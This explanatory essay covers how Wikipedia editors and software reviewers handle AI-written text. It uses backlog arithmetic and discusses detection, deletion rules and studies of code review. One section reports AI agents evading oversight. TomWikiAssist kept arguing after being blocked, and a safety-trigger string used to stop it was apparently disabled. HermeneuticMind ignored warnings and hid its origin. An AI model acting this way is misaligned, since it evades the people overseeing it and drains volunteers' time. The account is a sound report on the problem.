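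### Openness and secrecy

Wikipedia improves because anyone can see a mistake and correct it. Outsiders could likewise find the errors in MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam because the questions were public. But once a test is public, its answers can end up in training data, and the scores may show what a model remembers instead of what it can do. Keeping the test secret prevents this only if the people running it can keep the questions away from model developers. Outsiders also have to trust the owner of a secret test to find its errors, since they can't see the questions themselves.

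Because PeerBench delays publication, outsiders can find errors in a test only after it has affected models' scores. Suppose a pool always contains 1,000 questions, 6 per cent of new questions are faulty, and reviewers catch half of the faulty ones before use. About 30 faulty questions will be in the pool at any time, however quickly the public finds them after retirement. Publishing the models' answers at least lets someone recalculate the old scores. But the current scores depend on a few reviewers catching the errors, and three experts per problem weren't enough to do that for SWE-bench Verified.

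Another compromise, which Wohnig and colleagues also support, is to publish a practice set and keep the final test secret. If the same people wrote both in the same way, an audit of the practice set would show roughly how many errors to expect in the secret test, but not which of its questions were wrong.

The best protection against leaks is to give every model the same new test on the same day and then publish the test. However, this requires a constant supply of good questions and makes it harder to compare models that took different tests.

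In some subjects, new questions arise without anyone having to write them for a test. Kuo and colleagues interviewed an editor who compared collecting patrollers' judgements to "sticking a waterwheel in a river", because patrollers review new edits every day. A developer could test a model on edits made after its training ended, with the labels open to correction from the start. Later models might train on those edits, so the developer would have to keep replacing them. The same approach could work for software bugs or forecasts of news events, but not for anatomy, where a new question usually tests an old fact.

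## AI-written text and the limits of reviewer time

Open review works as long as patrollers can check and undo a bad contribution in less time than it takes to make one. They can revert an obscenity with one click, and a convincing false article used to take hours to write. A language model can now write one in about a minute, but a person still needs as long as before to check it.

Reviewers can handle a few slow cases as long as all the checking fits into the time they have. The effort of writing used to limit how much there was to check, and it gave editors a clue about whom to trust. Sage Ross is the chief technology officer of Wiki Education, a nonprofit that helps students and academics write for Wikipedia. In Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026), he says that editors have traditionally judged contributors by whether they write coherently and seem to know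 the subject. AI text passes both tests whether or not it is accurate. Magnus had a similar worry about volunteers who tidy up an article's style but leave its mistakes.

### How a backlog grows

The English Wikipedia was gaining more than 570 articles a day in 2020, according to The World's *Wikipedia's volunteer army* (2020). Suppose that a volunteer needs 10 minutes to check an ordinary new article and 30 minutes to check an AI-written one, because she has to open every source. Suppose also that volunteers have 120 hours a day for this work. Then

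growth in backlog per day = hours of checking needed − hours available.

The table adds AI-written articles to the 570 ordinary ones.

| AI-written articles per day | Share of all new articles | Checking needed per day | Backlog after 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 95 hours | None |
| 50 | 8% | 120 hours | None |
| 150 | 21% | 170 hours | 1,500 hours |
| 570 | 50% | 380 hours | 7,800 hours |

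The first 50 AI-written articles cause no backlog because the volunteers had 25 hours to spare. With 150 a day, the volunteers are more than 12 days behind after a month, and each new article waits longer than the one before. The earlier formula for the number of errors present relies on errors having a stable average lifetime, but here that lifetime keeps growing.

Volunteers probably wouldn't let the queue grow forever. They might spend 7 minutes on each article instead of 10 or 30, which would clear the backlog but let more errors through. So a short queue doesn't prove that reviewers are keeping up.

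### Cleaning up and deleting

In December 2023, editors on Wikipedia's Discord server noticed that some odd new articles had features in common, such as the phrase "stands as a testament" and a concluding section. They founded WikiProject AI Cleanup, a volunteer group that finds AI-written text and removes it if it breaks Wikipedia's rules. Its members reproduced the style with ChatGPT and collected its catchphrases, according to 404 Media's *The Editors Protecting Wikipedia from AI Hoaxes*.

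Ellia Lebleu, a co-founder of the group and a doctoral student in AI, described its work in an interview that IEEE Spectrum published in October 2026. Le Fil IA's *Comment les éditeurs de Wikipédia font en sorte que l'encyclopédie reste rédigée* (2026) summarises the interview in French. AI agents wrote the summary, and nobody read it before publication. By 2025 the signs of AI writing had become subtler, such as too many lists of three, and no single sign proved that AI had written a text. Volunteers therefore also look at behaviour, since someone who posts five articles of several thousand words each within five minutes probably didn't write them.

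The group's guide tells volunteers to start from a suspicious sentence, check whether its source supports it, and then look at the same person's other recent additions. The guide also recommends talking to the person before acting, according to the Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026) in *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源*. Talking first is fair to newcomers but takes more time.

A Wikipedia article proposed for deletion normally went through a seven-day discussion, according to The A.V. Club's *How Wikipedia identifies and removes AI slop*. *How Wikipedia is fighting AI slop content* quotes one editor's complaint that the false statements and references in AI text take "an incredible amount of experienced editor time to clean up". In 2025 editors agreed that an administrator could delete plainly machine-written pages without the discussion. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for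 AI Slop Articles* quotes the reasoning that fast generation is "problematic if we don't have a way to delete it just as quickly".

The rule, G15, covers pages with clear evidence of machine writing, such as a leftover reply from a chatbot or references that don't exist. A high score from an AI detector isn't enough, and neither is a single faulty citation, which might be a typing error or a dead link. The page's creator can object.

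If half of the 150 AI-written articles a day in the example have such evidence and take 2 minutes each to delete, the checking needed falls from 170 hours a day to 135, and the shortfall falls from 50 hours to 15. Most of the remaining work on AI text comes from the 75 articles without obvious signs.

### The rules on AI-written text

In November 2025 Wikipedia adopted a short guideline against using LLMs to write new articles from scratch (quoted in Willison, 2025). The guideline didn't cover additions to existing articles. Meanwhile, administrators were receiving more and more reports about LLMs, and editors "were being overwhelmed", according to an explanation quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*.

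On 20 March 2026 editors approved a broader guideline that prohibits using LLMs to generate or rewrite article text. Quartz's *Wikipedia editors ban AI-generated articles* gives the vote as 40 to 2. There are two exceptions:

- Editors may have an LLM suggest changes to their own writing, and may accept some of them after checking, as long as the LLM adds no content of its own. This wording comes from Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*.
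- Editors may use an LLM to help translate an article from another language into English if they know that language well enough to check the result.

The guideline also warns that some people naturally write like an LLM, so style alone doesn't justify action against them. heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist* reports that the German-language Wikipedia had already voted for a broader ban by a majority of almost two-thirds.

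A ban on AI-written text reduces the work of checking only if people obey it or reviewers can enforce it with little effort. It gives an editor a reason to remove AI text without disproving each claim, but she still has to establish that an AI wrote it.

Since September 2026, the English Wikipedia has also used software to try to stop some of this text before publication. A feature named Paste Check detects longer passages pasted from ChatGPT, Claude and several other chatbots, and prompts the editor to remove the text or give a reason for keeping it. This shifts a little of the work back to the contributor. The feature relies on hidden information copied along with the text, so it misses any text that lacks that information. It probably works best on people who don't know the rules.

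### An agent that argued back

In early March 2026 an account named TomWikiAssist began editing articles about AI safety and forecasting. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* lists "Long Bets", "Constitutional AI" and "Scalable Oversight" among the new articles the account wrote. Patrollers recognised the writing as AI-generated and flagged it on 6 March. The account then disclosed that it was an AI agent (a program that acts on its own over many steps) running on Anthropic's Claude.

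The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* recounts how one editor then silenced the agent by posting a string of characters designed to trigger a safety feature in Claude, and another blocked the account. The agent could still write on its own talk page, as blocked users usually can. When the blocking editor asked about the account's purpose several days later, the agent answered at length and named the person it said was its operator. An editor tried the string again, but it no longer worked, apparently because the operator had changed the agent's code. The agent then posted a complaint about the editor's conduct, citing Wikipedia's rules on civility and harassment, and lost access to the talk page too.

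The patrollers caught the articles quickly, and the agent did little damage to the encyclopedia, but the discussion took much more of the editors' time. A broader thread about AI agents, begun in February, drew more than 140 comments from over 36 people. Wikipedia's way of settling disputes assumes that arguing takes both sides some effort. An agent can write long replies and cite policies indefinitely with almost no effort from its operator, while everyone who answers spends time doing so.

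Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook* notes that editors identified the agent before they adopted the stricter guideline. Some editors argued that an older rule against bot-like editing already covered the agent, but others objected that an agent can edit as slowly as a person. On 19 March, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which had ignored warnings and used home internet connections to hide its origin. An agent that edited slowly, checked its sources and disclosed nothing might go unnoticed.

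### How much new text is AI-written

Lebleu worked with Pangram, which makes an AI detector, to estimate the share of new articles and drafts that AI had written. According to Le Fil IA, Pangram flagged about 20 per cent at the end of 2025 and 15 to 16 per cent in early 2026. It flagged nothing in text from before ChatGPT, so the figures are probably minimums.

The fall doesn't necessarily mean that people were submitting less AI text. Suppose 25 per cent of articles were AI-written throughout. A detector that caught 80 per cent of those would flag 20 per cent of all articles. If text from newer models was harder to detect and the detector caught only 62 per cent, it would flag 15.5 per cent. Lebleu doesn't know whether the fall came from Wikipedia's rules or from models that Pangram hadn't been trained to recognise. The November guideline might have contributed, but the March one probably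 came too late.

Earlier estimates were lower. In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff used two other detectors, set to flag about 1 per cent of human-written pages by mistake. *Artificial intelligence in Wikimedia projects* reports that they flagged about 5 per cent of 3,000 articles created in August 2024. If the 1 per cent rate held for new pages, about 30 of the 150 or so flagged articles could have been false alarms. Because the detectors differ, the difference between 5 and 20 per cent is not an exact measure of growth.

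Testing a detector on old text also doesn't show how well it handles current writing, because people today may have picked up phrases from chatbots or used one for permitted copyediting. An editor with 16 years' experience writes in *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?* that others wrongly accused them of adding AI text to an article they had mostly written, and that formal complaints were unsuccessful. This is one side of an unresolved dispute, but some such cases are inevitable. Given 570 human-written articles a day, even a detector with a 1 per cent false alarm rate would wrongly flag about six.

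None of these estimates measures accuracy. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that Pangram flagged 178 of 3,078 articles created through its programmes since 2022. The organisation's staff didn't object to AI use as long as the content was accurate, so they had to compare the text with its sources.

### Why a misdescribed source takes longer to check

Early chatbots often invented references. Models that can search the web do this less, but Lebleu says they frequently misreport what real sources contain. Ross says current models can produce accurate facts and suggest relevant sources, but usually fail to link a particular claim to a particular source.

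Suppose an article cites 20 books. If the books don't exist, a reviewer can discover this by searching a library catalogue, which takes about a minute per book. After a few failed searches, she has good evidence that a machine wrote the page, and an administrator may delete it. If the books are real, she has to get each one and find the relevant passage. At 10 minutes per citation, checking all 20 takes more than three hours.

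Showing that a source doesn't support a claim is also harder than showing that it does. One sentence can confirm a claim, but to rule out support a reviewer may have to read the whole chapter, possibly in another language. The article on the beetle *Estola albosignata* once had AI-written passages that cited real German and French publications. Both were off-topic, and 林 notes that the French one was about a different organism.

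Under the verifiability rule, an editor can remove each statement that its source doesn't support. She could also delete all the AI-written text after finding two or three bad citations. Deleting everything saves time but loses any accurate material, and human editors misattribute claims too. Oliver Wunsch, who teaches art history, says he could always find some unsupported claim in student work that Pangram had flagged. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because if 26.5 per cent of cited claims lack support, as Walden and colleagues estimated for Wikipedia's biographies, and the errors are independent, about 95 per cent of articles with ten such claims will contain at least one error. A fair test would compare how often claims lack support in flagged and unflagged work.

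A member of the cleanup project has built an AI tool that compares a page's claims with its references. Suppose it checks 200 citations, of which 50 don't support their claims. If it flags 40 of those and wrongly flags 15 good ones, reviewers have to open 55 sources instead of 200. At ten minutes each, that takes about 9 hours instead of 33. But reviewers also miss ten bad citations, which may be the hardest for a model to detect, perhaps because it misreads the source in the same way as the model that wrote the text.

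Even a citation that supports its claim can be worthless if AI generated the source. Next, a French news site, has identified about 20,000 French-language news sites as largely AI-generated. In November 2026, LaLIST's *Sites d’infos générés par IA* (2026) reported that more than 30,000 Wikipedia references led to 2,187 of them. An editor who opened one of these pages might find that it supports the claim. But once someone has judged a whole site unreliable, software can find every reference to it, which takes much less time than examining each page separately.

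### AI help that editors accept

Wikipedia's editors object less to AI when its work is easy to check. Wiki Education's *Vibe coding and Wikipedia, explained* (2026) describes tools that volunteers built with AI-written code, including one that helps editors find Indian villages that have no article. A bot on the Malayalam Wikipedia has reviewed nearly 3,500 articles and made more than 10,000 grammar corrections. Its creator, Netha Hussain, says that the whole community has to agree before such a bot starts running. A reader of Malayalam can judge a grammar correction without opening a source.

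Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, said in June 2026 that AI agents could alert editors to news they would otherwise miss, but that Wikipedia wouldn't let agents edit articles directly because they can't be trusted (InternetUA, *Нема довіри. Вікіпедія не дозволить штучному інтелекту редагувати статті*, 2026). Such alerts could help editors find outdated articles. For example, an agent could flag a new drug warning and leave the rewriting to a person. But checking too many irrelevant alerts would use up the time they were meant to save.

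### Twice as much code, with no more reverts

Software companies also have large amounts of AI-written work to review, and one company's records suggest that reviewers can cope. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company set a goal of doubling the number of accepted pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer. It came close in April 2026, when about 90 per cent of pull requests were labelled as AI-written. Neither the share of pull requests later reverted nor the rate of later fixes rose.

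Over the same period, the load on each reviewer doubled. Automated review came to cover more pull requests than human review, and human reviewers increasingly approved code without comment.

A stable revert rate could mean that the code was as good as before or that reviewers were missing more of the bad changes. These invented figures show how the second could happen.

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
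| Changes accepted | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Bad changes | 50 (5%) | 150 (7.5%) |
| Share of bad changes that someone notices | 60% | 40% |
| Changes reverted | 30 (3%) | 60 (3%) |
| Bad changes left in place | 20 | 90 |

The revert rate is 3 per cent in both columns, although more than four times as many bad changes remain.

However, a large rise in serious faults would probably have led to more fixes, so He and colleagues' results are decent evidence against a collapse in quality. They are weaker evidence about security holes or confusing code, which may cause no trouble for years. Output was also highest at the end of the study, which left little time for the newest faults to appear.

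Other studies suggest that less thorough review is common. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations. A person other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests with no detected AI use, and the rate for those with AI was typically about 8 percentage points lower. By June 2026, the number of reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36 per cent of its early-2024 level for pull requests with AI and 46 per cent for the others. Some of the others may contain undetected AI code, and reviewers may have moved their discussions elsewhere.

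*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests to open-source projects by people working with AI were closed without an explicit review. Contributors with little responsibility for the existing code had their pull requests approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. Wikipedia's patrollers do roughly the opposite, since they watch newcomers most closely.

To find out whether quality fell after it adopted AI, a company could have experienced developers review random samples of accepted changes from before and after. The developers would review every change with equal care, without being told which period it came from.

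### Grokipedia, an encyclopedia without volunteer editors

Another way to deal with a shortage of reviewers is to avoid relying on them. In October 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written entirely by its language model, Grok. xAI presented it as a more neutral alternative to Wikipedia. By November, it had more than a million articles.

*What did Elon change?* (2025) compared the two encyclopedias' citations, using the ratings that Wikipedia's editors give to commonly discussed sources.

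| Share of citations | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Generally reliable sources | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Generally unreliable sources | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Blacklisted sources | 0.04% | 0.1% |

About 5.5 per cent of Grokipedia's articles cited at least one blacklisted source, roughly nine times the share on Wikipedia. The comparison favours Wikipedia somewhat, because its editors wrote the ratings and try to follow them. Most citations in both encyclopedias also fall outside these three categories.

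The evidence on neutrality supports the same conclusion but is less direct. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) had four LLM judges rate articles about members of governments, and the judges rated more of Grokipedia's articles than Wikipedia's as biased. The judges may share political leanings.

*LLMPEDIA* confirmed 79.1 per cent of the Grokipedia claims it checked, found 1.8 per cent false, and could neither confirm nor refute about 19 per cent. The encyclopedia that its researchers generated from a model's memory did better, with 86.0 per cent confirmed and 0.8 per cent false. These figures don't show how Grokipedia compares with Wikipedia, because the study used Wikipedia as one of its standards. Grokipedia is supposed to replace Wikipedia's volunteers, but its wording is often close to theirs, so it may owe part of its accuracy to them.

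Some of Grokipedia's mistakes came from combining facts about different people. One article mixed up a politician and a basketball player, and another merged three people into one. On Wikipedia, any reader who noticed such a mistake could correct it. xAI hasn't disclosed how it produces Grokipedia's articles, so outsiders can't tell whether the process includes a check for these mistakes.
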